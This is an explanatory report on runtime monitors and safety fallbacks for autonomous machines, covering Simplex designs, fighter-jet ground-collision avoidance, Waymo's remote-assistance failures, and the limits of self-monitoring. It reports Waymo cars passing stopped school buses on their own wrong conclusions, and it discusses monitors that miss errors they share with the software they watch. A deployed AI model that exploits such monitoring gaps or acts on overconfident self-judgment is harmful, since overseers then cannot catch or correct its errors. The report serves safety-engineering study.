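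Designers can sometimes give a person more time to take over by making the machine look further ahead. *Safe Handover in Mixed-Initiative Control for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues, 2020) proposes a planner that simulates a car's coming decisions and searches for situations the car can't handle. If the planner finds a way to avoid such a situation, the driver needn't take over. Otherwise, the driver gets an earlier warning and an explanation. The paper describes a planned simulator study of these warnings but reports no results.

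Rueß (2022) notes in *Systems Challenges for Trustworthy Embodied Systems* that safety engineering usually relies on a human operator as the final fallback, as with today's aircraft autopilots. When there is too little time for a human to take over, the fallback has to be another machine.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

Runtime assurance is a design in which a simple, verified monitor can replace a complex controller's command with a safe one while the machine runs. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered. It works in a repeating cycle:

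1. The complex controller, such as a neural network, proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts where the machine will be a moment later if it follows that command.
3. The monitor checks whether the safe controller could still prevent harm from there.
4. If it could, the command goes through. If not, the safe controller takes over.
5. The complex controller gets control back once a set condition is met, such as a clear path ahead.

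The switching boundary separates the situations in which the safe controller can still prevent harm from those in which it is too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 mph. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can save it. For a car heading straight at a wall, the boundary is a speed:

highest safe speed = √(2 × braking rate × distance to the wall)

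For example, a car travelling at 17 metres per second (61 km/h) is 20 metres from a wall and can brake at 8 metres per second squared. The complex controller issues a command to hold that speed. A tenth of a second later the car would be 18.3 metres from the wall, where the highest safe speed is 17.1 metres per second, so the monitor allows the command. The controller then issues the same command. This would bring the car to 16.6 metres from the wall, where the limit is 16.3 metres per second, so the monitor rejects the command and the safe controller brakes, stopping the car in 18.1 of the remaining 18.3 metres.

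Real designs add a buffer because the calculation's assumptions can be wrong. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, it hits the wall at about 43 km/h.

The monitor doesn't depend on how the complex controller reaches its decisions, so engineers can replace the neural network without verifying the monitor again. A self-monitor can still help by triggering the switch earlier when the network's output looks unreliable. If the self-monitor misses an error, the car gets no early warning, but the boundary still protects it.

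That protection depends on detecting the wall. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) builds on a lidar detector simple enough for engineers to prove which obstacles it will find. The guarantee covers obstacles tall enough for their distance, and the detector cannot identify what it finds. In an earlier version of the design, the safety layer could respond only with a full stop, which made the car overcautious.

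The new version first reports which limit the learned software's plan broke and requests another plan. It overrides the software only if the new plan also fails the check. Bansal and colleagues prove that every command that gets through is safe if the check is sound, a safe action is always available and the car stays within the conditions the check was designed for. The last condition is again a problem, because the car may leave its operating domain without detecting that it has.

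Hobbs and colleagues also describe a gentler alternative to switching, a filter that chooses the safe command closest to the one the controller proposed. If a car has to slow down a little to stay safe, the filter slows it only that much, whereas switching to the safe controller might make the car brake as hard as possible.

### The system that pulls fighter jets out of dives

Auto GCAS applies the Simplex design to a human controller. Its computer continually predicts the path the jet would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up at five times the force of gravity, and compares this path with a stored terrain map plus a safety margin. According to Air Force Reserve Command, the recovery begins as soon as the predicted path touches the terrain profile. It ends once the jet will clear the ground.

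The designers deliberately made the trigger late. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground at various angles and speeds and started to recover when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the designers concluded that an automatic recovery wouldn't bother pilots if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. By then, a pilot aware of the danger would already have pulled up.

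The designers' first priority was to do no harm, their second was not to interfere with the pilot, and their third was to prevent collisions. The system therefore stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, and when a component it depends on has failed. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order of priorities was critical to pilots' acceptance of the system. One pilot said that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch it off.

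Pilots also wanted final authority over the aircraft. Mark Skoog, who worked on the early flight tests, said that overriding the autopilot for just 0.3 seconds could lose hundreds of feet of altitude, according to a safety document from NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre. Pilots of the operational system can still interrupt a recovery or turn the system off, and Hobbs and colleagues found that the off switch helped pilots trust it. The designers accepted less protection in each emergency so that pilots would leave the system on.

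Lockheed Martin, which helped develop Auto GCAS, credits it with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, perhaps because its figure is older. Deciding what counts as a save can also be difficult. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that the Air Force Safety Center credits the software with three F-22 saves, while Lockheed Martin is sure of only one.

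Even the lower F-16 count is good evidence that the design works, because flying an undamaged jet into the ground accounted for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Weber (2024), *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*. The laboratory's figure of 98% of these crashes being preventable with the system is an estimate, not a count of crashes prevented. The technology is spreading. The US Navy will begin to install Auto GCAS on its Super Hornet and Growler jets, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*. Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* reported in December 2026 that Israel's defence ministry had ordered a system for its F-16s that takes over before a crash even if the pilot is unconscious.

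Because Auto GCAS corrects a human's error, the same design can protect a remote-controlled machine. The monitor and the safe controller would be on board, so latency on the link wouldn't delay them. An onboard monitor might have stopped Tesla's remote drivers from hitting a fence and a barricade, if its sensors had detected them. But fighter jets are an unusually easy case, because the ground doesn't move, the map shows where it is, and pulling up is nearly always right. A car in traffic faces moving obstacles that no map contains, and its best manoeuvre may be to brake, swerve or stay where it is.

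### When stopping is dangerous

A safe controller needs a safe state to bring the machine to. Many ground vehicles can stop, but a stopped car can itself cause a crash. A driver at 70 mph who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 117 metres to stop. If a driverless car has stopped in the lane just beyond a bend and is visible from only 80 metres away, that driver will have to swerve or hit it. It would be safer for the car to continue slowly to the next lay-by, if it can still steer and detect obstacles reliably. Stopping on a level crossing or across a fire station exit is even worse.

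An aeroplane can't stop in flight. Hobbs and colleagues explain that designers of fixed-wing aircraft can use a circling path as the safe state, much as designers of ground vehicles use a standstill. Circling keeps the aircraft clear of obstacles while someone works on the problem, but it uses fuel and needs a working engine, which the Predator that crashed near Nogales no longer had. A drone with rotors can hover or land, though landing is a poor choice above a crowd.

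A surgical robot's safe state changes during the operation. Before the first incision, the robot can freeze. If it is holding a blood vessel shut, it has to keep its grip, because letting go could cause heavy bleeding. If its needle is in tissue that moves as the patient breathes, a rigid arm could tear the tissue. The surgical team therefore needs a way to free the instruments by hand and finish the operation without the robot.

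### Learning when to ask

When there is time to ask, the machine has to decide which questions are worth a person's attention. KnowNo bases this decision on its confidence in each option. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, have the machine learn it from people's responses. Their system can carry out each action at one of four levels:

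- With no autonomy, a person does it.
- With verified autonomy, the machine proposes the action and waits for approval.
- With supervised autonomy, the machine acts while a person watches and can override it.
- With unsupervised autonomy, the machine acts alone.

The machine records each approval, refusal and override, and uses them to predict how the person will respond in similar situations. It then chooses the permitted level of autonomy with the lowest expected penalty, which includes a penalty for using the person's help. It needs a person's permission before it tries a level that its rules don't yet permit, so it can't give itself more freedom by experimenting on a busy road.

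Basich and colleagues tested this with a simulated delivery robot that had to cross roads and open doors on a campus. On its first trip, the robot asked for approval for 46% of its actions. By trip 150, it did 87.5% of them alone and left the rest to a person. This took about 275 responses from the person, most of them on early trips. When the robot had a different errand each time, it needed about 375 responses over 450 trips to learn the best level of autonomy for nearly every situation on the campus.

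The "best" level here is the most efficient one given how a particular person responds, so the machine learns what its supervisor will accept. Basich and colleagues acknowledge that a supervisor who misunderstands the machine can limit its autonomy unnecessarily. A supervisor who trusts it too much is more dangerous, because repeatedly approving risky crossings will teach the robot to make them alone. A gap in the robot's perception does less harm. If it can open only push doors but can't tell them from pull doors, the supervisor's correct answers will follow no pattern it can detect, and it will keep relying on people at doors.

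Basich and colleagues also simulated a car stuck behind an obstacle, which shows how the time budget limits learning. The car can wait for permission before it moves into the oncoming lane. Once it is in that lane, stopping to wait is no longer safe, so the designers rule out requests for approval and rely on a person to override the car if necessary. That person has only seconds to act, a task people do badly. The car should therefore resolve any doubt about the whole manoeuvre before it enters the oncoming lane.

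### Showing people the machine's confidence

A machine can also report its confidence and let people decide when to step in. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) summarises experiments with people who supervised a simulated delivery robot. Those who received two kinds of report on the robot's confidence completed more deliveries on average than the other groups, but trusted the robot only slightly more.

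Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, also measured how much control people took. They paid 155 people online to guide a simulated robot across a grid with hidden craters that would end the mission. Participants could drive the robot themselves or let it drive, switching at any time, or they could abort the mission. Before some missions, the robot reported its confidence on a five-step scale from "very bad" to "very good". These reports came from 100 simulated runs of the mission for some participants and were random for others.

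Missions with accurate reports failed significantly less often than missions with no report. Participants also aborted missions more often when they had accurate reports, so part of the improvement may have come from giving up on hard missions. Aborting can be the right decision with an expensive robot, but it leaves the mission unfinished.

The accurate reports did not significantly increase participants' trust in the robot's capability or reliability. The robot's driving performance had a large effect on both kinds of trust. Conlon and colleagues suggest that their questionnaire may have missed trust in the robot's self-assessment, because it covered only performance.

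Participants did more of the driving after a report of low confidence and left more of it to the robot after a report of high confidence. They tended to do this even when the reports were random, so inaccurate reports could lead people to take over at the wrong times. Conlon and colleagues also warn that a report made before a long mission can go out of date, leaving the operator to rely on confidence the robot no longer has.

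## What has happened when driverless cars ask people for help?

Remote assistance for driverless cars is the largest working example of a machine that alerts a person when it is uncertain. Conlon and colleagues' volunteers guided a simulated robot, whereas Waymo's cars send requests for help to paid staff while carrying passengers through traffic. The arrangement failed in two well-documented ways within a month. During a blackout in San Francisco, the cars sent more requests than the staff could answer in time, and in Austin a remote assistant gave a wrong answer about a school bus.

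### How the cars ask

At Waymo, the car starts each request for help. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a car that encounters an unusual pattern of traffic cones at a construction site and asks which lane they are meant to close. A remote assistant sees live video from the car's outside cameras and a 3D model of what the car has detected, and can rewind the video to see what led up to the question. The assistant can answer the question, ask the car to use a particular lane, or propose a path.

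The car then decides whether to follow the advice. In a letter to Senator Markey (2026), Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, described a car that delayed taking an assistant's suggested route because it had detected a cyclist who would soon be in the way.

The assistants don't watch the cars between requests. They wait in a pool, and software gives each request to someone certified to handle it. McNamara wrote that an answer takes seconds on average and that the car usually resolves the question before the answer arrives. A car may also ask as an extra precaution when it could confidently proceed. Waymo has thus set a low threshold for asking for help, which produces many unnecessary questions, but these do little harm as long as an assistant is free.

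Waymo retrains its assistants every six months and decertifies them immediately after a mistake. It judges them on accuracy and speed, so they also have a reason to hurry.

After a collision, a Waymo car alerts an assistant to confirm what happened, but Waymo designed it to pull over without waiting for a reply. Koopman recommended after the Cruise collision that cars wait for a person. McNamara did not explain how a Waymo car would determine that nobody was trapped underneath.

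In February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). About half work in Arizona and Michigan, and the other half work in the Philippines. A team in the United States handles collisions and calls from the emergency services.

Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare*, from September 2026, reports that the fleet has since grown to over 3,800 cars but still gives the figure of 70 assistants. If that figure is still right, there are now about 54 cars per assistant. McNamara wrote that cars ask for help less often per mile as the software improves, and that staffing will change accordingly.

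### A wrong answer in Austin

Shortly before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required approaching drivers to stop. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes what happened next from video.

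An empty Waymo car approaching a school bus from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three other cars then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth car passed, an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. There was no crash.

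The car detected enough to stop and ask the right question. The assistant then gave the wrong answer, and the NTSB has not explained why. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asks whether the assistant lacked a US driving licence or saw an outdated picture. Neither is likely. The assistant was in Michigan, and the workers whom Waymo doesn't require to hold US licences are in the Philippines. Waymo's median one-way latency to its American centres is 0.15 seconds, which is far too short to hide stop arms that stay out while children board. It is more plausible that the assistant had a poor view or looked too quickly, and the cars driving past may have made it seem that the bus was not loading.

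The car's check on the answer also failed to stop the error. McNamara wrote that the car rejects suggested paths that are unsafe in current conditions, as it did with the cyclist. But the assistant in Austin supplied a fact about the bus. A path past the bus can be clear at that moment and still be illegal and dangerous to a child who runs out. The car also couldn't easily check the fact, because it had asked about something it couldn't confidently determine itself.

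The car could still have combined the answer with its own evidence. Suppose a car estimates a 90% chance that a bus's signals are active, and assistants get such questions wrong 2% of the time. Out of 1,000 such buses, 900 have active signals, and the assistants wrongly answer "No" for 18 of them. They correctly answer "No" for 98 of the other 100. So after a "No", the chance that the signals are active is still 18 in 116, or about 16%.

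A driver shouldn't take that risk to save a minute. If the car needed the same answer from a second assistant, the chance would fall to about 0.4%, provided that the same bad view didn't mislead both. Waymo hasn't disclosed how sure its car was on 12 January. A stricter rule would keep the car stopped until its own sensors also showed that the stop arms were in. Cars would then sometimes wait needlessly beside a parked bus, but that is far less harmful than hitting a child.

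### The earlier violations and the recall

Waymo's cars had already passed many stopped school buses in Austin that school year, at first for a different reason. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted on 10 December 2025, traces the violations to a software release from August. Waymo had programmed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles such as buses. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, and a car that had stopped for a school bus could now drive on because its software determined that it was in the way.

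This was a worse failure of self-monitoring than the one on 12 January because, as far as the recall report shows, these cars acted on their own wrong conclusion and moved off without asking anyone.

Waymo updated the software in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The new version no longer prioritizes getting out of the way over staying still for a bus with active signals. But this change helps little if an assistant tells the car that the signals are off.

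The school district had documented 19 violations by 24 November, when NHTSA's Tanya Topka asked Waymo about them in an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025). The district wanted Waymo to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school. Waymo refused, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, which also reports at least four violations between the update and late January. By then the district had counted 23 in total, according to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026).

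Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, replied that its cars safely handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week and do better than human drivers, who had committed more than 10,000 such violations a year in Austin. The five other cars that passed the bus on 12 January suggest that people often break this rule. But Austin has far more human drivers than Waymo cars, so a fair comparison requires knowing how often each kind of driver met a stopped bus.

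Neither federal investigation has reached a conclusion. The NTSB has added an incident from 25 March to its inquiry, according to Talk1370, a local radio station. In September 2026 the agency still listed the cause as undetermined. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would mean 2027 or early 2028.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether a repair was adequate, covering 2,895 of Waymo's cars. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished the update. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

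The total number of incidents is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The number of later incidents that involved an assistant is not public either. Waymo mainly needs to change how its cars treat assistants' answers if most of them did, but if few did, the software still has a fault that the update missed.

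### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo had more than 800 cars in the Bay Area, according to Jacobs's *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers should, but they sometimes ask a human assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, a precaution that dates from the company's early service.

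Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* gives the company's account. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog built up. Some answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo eventually suspended the service and had the cars pull over and park.

During a December power outage in San Francisco, Waymo's cars stopped for at least two minutes nearly 1,600 times, according to company data that Wang (2026) reports in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, lists at least three cars that directly hindered the emergency services. Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation itself.

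City dispatchers called Waymo's line for first responders 31 times. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that emergency staff once spent 53 minutes on hold. Requests for help from the cars had surged at the same time as the emergency calls, so the people who could have moved the cars were hardest to reach when the cars were most in the way.

### How long would the queue be?

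Waymo says only that each answer takes seconds. If it takes 30 seconds, one assistant can answer 120 requests an hour and 70 assistants can answer 8,400, which is 2.8 per car for a fleet of 3,000. If cars elsewhere had needed no help, the 800 cars around San Francisco could each have asked about ten questions an hour.

That should have been plenty on average. Even if all 7,000 crossings had happened within two hours and each had involved a question, the assistants would have received 3,500 requests an hour, less than half of what they could answer.

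But the traffic lights failed together, so the requests would have come in bursts. The fan-out formula leaves out this kind of common-cause failure. If 400 cars ask for help at once, 70 assistants need six rounds to answer them. At 30 seconds per answer, the last car waits three minutes. If each answer takes 90 seconds, because the junction is jammed and the assistant has to work out which cars can move, the last car waits nine minutes. The waiting cars also block others, which may then ask for help too.

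The order in which assistants answer requests also matters. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so an assistant may have to free one car before another can move. A system that treats each car separately could put the car at the back first. Smith suggests that sorting and assigning requests poorly may have lengthened the delays beyond what a shortage of assistants alone would cause.

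Accounts differ on whether the cars could reach the assistants. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* reports that the 5G mobile network failed and cut the cars off, and that 63 of them stopped in intersections. Waymo blames the backlog of requests for help. Both explanations could be true in different parts of the city.

A car that has entered a junction needs to be able to leave it even if no one answers its request for help. Smith argues that a car that pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, may belong at SAE Level 3 rather than Level 4, because it has not reached a minimal risk condition by itself.

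### Asking less often

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. The staffing and emergency plans were inadequate, but Waymo had also programmed the cars to ask for confirmation of something they could usually do alone, and these requests filled the queue. An unnecessary question is a kind of false alarm. It takes a few seconds of an assistant's time on a normal day, but in a blackout it can delay the answer to a car that is blocking an ambulance.

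To reduce the cars' requests for help, Waymo began sending them information about regional power cuts so that they would cross dark junctions more decisively. It also promised better emergency plans. Reducing requests is sensible for dark signals, since the cars had just crossed thousands of them.

It won't help in an emergency that raises questions the cars can't answer alone. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Koopman said that regulators should now require proof that the companies can handle an earthquake. In the same article, Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, called for federal rules requiring backup remote operations for catastrophic failures.

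Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, has a more general safeguard. It monitors how busy its assistants are and, if necessary, brings in more of them, moves requests to another centre or reduces the number of robotaxis available. Reducing the number available limits how many new trips add to a surge in requests, but it can't remove cars that are already stuck.

The margin will shrink if fleets grow faster than their support staff. Claims Journal links to reports that Waymo plans to expand to 20,000 cars. With 70 assistants and 30 seconds per answer, each car could ask one question every two hours and 23 minutes. Waymo will presumably hire more assistants, but it needs enough for the busiest hour as well as the average one.

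Remote assistance also has limits when the public, rather than the car, urgently needs someone to intervene (Axios, *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators*, 2026). Since July 2026, California has required a telephone line and a voice link, which give firefighters another way to reach a person, provided someone answers.

### What seven companies told Senator Markey

In February 2026, Markey asked Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox how they use remote staff. All seven replied, and his office published its findings and their letters at the end of March. Only Tesla said that its staff may drive a car remotely. The others described arrangements much like Waymo's.

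The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found large differences in latency:

| Company | Typical one-way latency | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo | 150 ms for US centres, 250 ms for centres abroad | No figure published |
| Nuro | 200 ms | No figure published |
| Motional | 300 ms from car to assistant, 80 ms back | No figure published |
| Zoox | No figure published | 333 ms |
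| Aurora and Tesla | No figure published | No figure published |

Markey's office treats these differences as a serious safety risk and asks for standards. The companies reply that latency matters much less for advice than for remote driving. Gerardo Interiano writes in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026) that Aurora's driverless trucks must remain safe even if no assistant responds, for example by pulling off the freeway. Zoox writes that if an assistant's view of the scene is out of date, the car will not act on advice that conflicts with what is there.

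The companies are mostly right about latency. If a stationary car waits ten seconds for an answer, the extra 0.1 seconds from using an assistant in the Philippines is 1% of the wait. The blackout showed that the time an assistant takes to become free and understand the scene matters far more. But Markey's office is right that a fallback such as pulling over assumes the car can get out of traffic without help, and many cars in San Francisco did not do so.

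All seven companies also said that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but Markey's office cites the Austin school bus case as a reason to doubt this. That case refutes the claim that a car will always reject unsafe advice, but not the narrower claim that a car won't follow a suggested path into an object it has detected. Regulators could test the two claims separately by giving cars wrong facts as well as unsafe paths.

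The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) also announced that the senator had asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's remote assistance and was working on a bill to regulate it. The bill would cover where assistants work, their qualifications, latency and what companies must report.

### The answers nobody has published

None of the seven companies would say how often its vehicles ask for help. May Mobility argued that the numbers aren't comparable between companies and could mislead. Waymo called them trade secrets and added that the raw number is a poor measure of the software because the cars resolve most requests themselves. That is a fair objection to publishing a single total, which would mix checks for litter on the seats with questions about school buses, but reporting each type of request separately would address it.

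The number of assistants puts only a very loose upper limit on how often the cars get help. At 30 seconds per answer, 70 people working around the clock could answer about 1.4 million requests a week. Waymo's cars drove about four million miles a week in February, so on average they received at most one answer every 2.8 miles. The true rate could be a hundred times lower.

In 2022, about 90% of Motional's remote interactions concerned unusual stationary obstacles. That share has since fallen to about 6%, which Motional credits to better lane changes and other ways of avoiding obstacles. These percentages don't show whether the total number of requests rose or fell. Motional also trains its software on plans that people have reviewed, so an answer to one car can help the whole fleet.

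Markey also asked the companies to report every crash or near miss in which remote assistance had played a part. Only Motional said plainly that it had had none. Waymo and May Mobility treated the information as confidential, and Aurora repeated that its assistants don't operate the trucks.

The known failures can't show how well the arrangement works without a count of the requests that succeeded. The wrong answer in Austin could be one error in a hundred questions about school buses or one in a hundred thousand. It is also unknown how often a car rejected a wrong answer, or how often an assistant's right answer prevented a crash.

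Crash rates don't show how much of the safety benefit comes from the assistants' answers. This is true of Waymo's own figures and of those from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent group, which found that Waymo's cars crash 68% less often per mile than human drivers, as Domonoske (2026) reports in *Are robotaxis finally here?*. Waymo logs every exchange between an assistant and a car, and could publish the error rate for each type of question without revealing how its software works.

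## How far can a system be trusted to judge itself?

Waymo's error rates are private, but a model with invented numbers can show which rates matter most and how a self-monitor can do harm even if it catches nearly every error.

### A worked model with invented numbers

Suppose a machine makes 1,000,000 decisions and gets 1,000 of them wrong. Its self-monitor catches 90% of the errors and falsely flags 1% of the correct decisions. It raises 900 real alerts and 9,990 false alarms, so only about 8% of its alerts are real.

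An operator checks every alert and fixes 95% of the real errors among them, which leaves 45. In 1% of the false alarms, the operator changes a correct decision, which adds about 100 errors. Together with the 100 errors that the monitor missed, about 245 remain. A perfect operator would still leave those 100, because nobody checks the errors that raise no alert.

Each row below changes one number and keeps the rest.

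| Change | Alerts | Share that are real | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,890 | 8% | 245 |
| Monitor catches 99% of errors | 10,980 | 9% | 159 |
| Monitor catches 50% of errors | 10,490 | 5% | 625 |
| Monitor falsely flags 0.1% of correct decisions | 1,899 | 47% | 155 |
| Monitor falsely flags 5% of correct decisions | 50,850 | 2% | 645 |
| Operator fixes only 50% of real errors | 10,890 | 8% | 650 |
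| Operator spoils 10% of false alarms | 10,890 | 8% | 1,144 |
| Machine makes only 100 errors | 10,089 | 1% | 114 |

Cutting the monitor's missed detections to a tenth helps about as much as cutting its false alarms to a tenth. In the last two rows, the system does worse than it would with no monitor and no operator. If the operator mishandles more than about 8.6% of the false alarms, they introduce more errors than they fix. The same happens if engineers make the machine ten times as reliable and change nothing else, because the operator then has only 90 real alerts to work on but still mishandles about 100 false ones. A monitor that is worth having today may therefore need a lower false-alarm rate to remain useful once the machine improves.

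Under remote control, the person makes all 1,000,000 decisions. To leave fewer than 245 errors, they would have to make less than one mistake in about 4,100 decisions. If they made one mistake in 1,000 decisions, like the machine, they would leave 1,000 errors. However, a remote driver watches the road the whole time and may correct a mistake before it does harm. An operator who sees only alerts can't correct the 100 errors that the monitor misses.

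The invented monitor is much better than some real ones. When Yatbaz and colleagues set their lidar monitor to catch 90% of errors, it falsely flagged 64% of the correct frames. In the model, that would produce about 640,000 alerts, and the operator would spoil nearly 6,400 correct decisions while fixing 855 wrong ones. However, the model treats every error as equally harmful, although a needless stop usually does less damage than a missed pedestrian. It also assumes the machine can safely wait for the operator's answer.

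### Shared blind spots

In the model, the monitor has the same 90% chance of catching any error. In practice, a monitor with the same sensors or training data as the software it monitors tends to miss the same things. If both were trained on pictures with too few people in yellow, the monitor probably won't flag the error when the software fails to detect a person in yellow.

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested monitors for software that finds the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft. One monitor compared the software's internal features with those recorded during correct detections. Another measured only simple properties of each picture, such as its brightness. When the researchers added heavy noise to the pictures, the software got 82% of them wrong. The monitor that used internal features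 missed 94% of these errors, and the one that measured only the pictures missed none.

The monitor achieved that perfect score by rejecting every picture, which makes the result less impressive. With the lightest noise, it rejected 99.8% of the pictures, even though the software was still right on 68% of them. A monitor with no connection to the software avoids the software's blind spots but can't determine which pictures the software can handle.

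Using a different AI model as the monitor may not help much either. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that language models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Kaddour, Patel and colleagues had models from three companies predict whether their own attempts at programming tasks would succeed. All three made the same prediction for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

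The standard remedy is independence, through different sensors, models and teams. ISO 26262 lets engineers divide a strict safety requirement between two components only if the components are sufficiently independent. Engineers have to consider both single causes that could make both components fail and failures that could spread from one to the other.

Having different teams write software independently prevents shared failures less than one might hope. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities independently write 27 versions of the same program, then ran each version on a million test cases. The versions failed on the same cases far more often than chance would explain. Some cases are harder than others, and programmers working separately can make the same mistake on them.

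Adding a second monitor can increase the total number of errors, even if it is fully independent of the first. Suppose the second monitor is as good as the first, and the operator checks every decision that either one flags. Missed errors fall from 100 to 10, but false alarms nearly double, and the operator turns about 100 more correct decisions into errors. About 258 errors remain, slightly more than with one monitor.

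### Confident errors

A monitor that looks for low confidence misses the many errors that systems make with high confidence. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked AI models to estimate their chances of completing computer tasks before attempting them. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, gave itself an 88% chance at one task but failed all 32 attempts. The larger GLM-5.2 gave itself the same 88% chance and succeeded 26 times, so the estimates alone could not have shown which model to rely on.

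Measuring how far an input is from the training data can also miss the network's errors. Rueß and Burton point out that this measure assigns zero uncertainty to any picture in the training set, even one that the network misclassifies. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) warn in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that very good scores at detecting unfamiliar inputs can give a false impression of safety, because safety depends on whether the monitor rejects wrong answers.

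Even when a system is confident in a wrong answer, its internal activity may show signs of the error. *Detecting Neural Network Failures through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (2026) reports that methods based on confidence had an AUROC of 50–55%, close to chance, while a monitor of how activity changes from layer to layer inside the network averaged 79%. But the monitor's results varied by about 25 points either way, so in some tests it probably did little better than chance. Caution is also warranted because Advani and colleagues found no clear benefit from using a driving system's internal features in addition to its outputs.

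A system can judge itself better when its readings are checked against separate sensors or physical laws, as the wheel-speed monitor in the Cruise collision showed. But these checks will still miss an error that conflicts with nothing the machine can measure. The only protection against such errors is a limit that applies however confident the machine is, such as a low maximum speed near schools.

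### Who monitors the monitor?

A monitor that checks a machine's software for errors may itself be wrong, and adding a second monitor to check the first only postpones the problem. Engineers usually answer that the chain of monitors can end at a layer simple enough to verify. In a Simplex design, for instance, they can build the monitor and the switch by traditional methods, which, as Rueß and Burton put it, takes the AI component off the safety-critical path.

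Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, express this answer mathematically. They consider a system with two channels, either of which can make it safe. Channel A is complex and presumably has faults, so engineers can only estimate how often it fails. Channel B is so simple and thoroughly analysed that it may have no faults.

Engineers can't just multiply the two failure rates, because the situations that defeat A may also defeat B. But they can use the probability that B is imperfect:

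probability that both fail ≤ probability that A fails × probability that B is imperfect

If B is perfect, it never fails, so the two can't fail together. If B is imperfect, at worst it fails every time A does. Suppose A fails in 1 of every 1,000 dangerous situations, and the engineers have good grounds to be 99% sure that B is perfect. The pair then fails in at most 1 of every 100,000.

The estimates for A and B may still be linked. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues explain in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* that an assessor's beliefs about the two won't be independent. For example, an assessor who has misunderstood the danger may be too optimistic about both.

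A more basic difficulty is that the monitor may not be simple. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) notes that a monitor should meet a higher standard of assurance than the function it monitors. Yet the decision to switch may involve uncertainty and itself need AI, and verifying the monitor is then at least as hard as verifying the original function. The example in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) uses machine learning in only one of the monitor's sensors. The guards, which check whether the machine is within its limits, don't use it because machine learning might make them impossible to verify.

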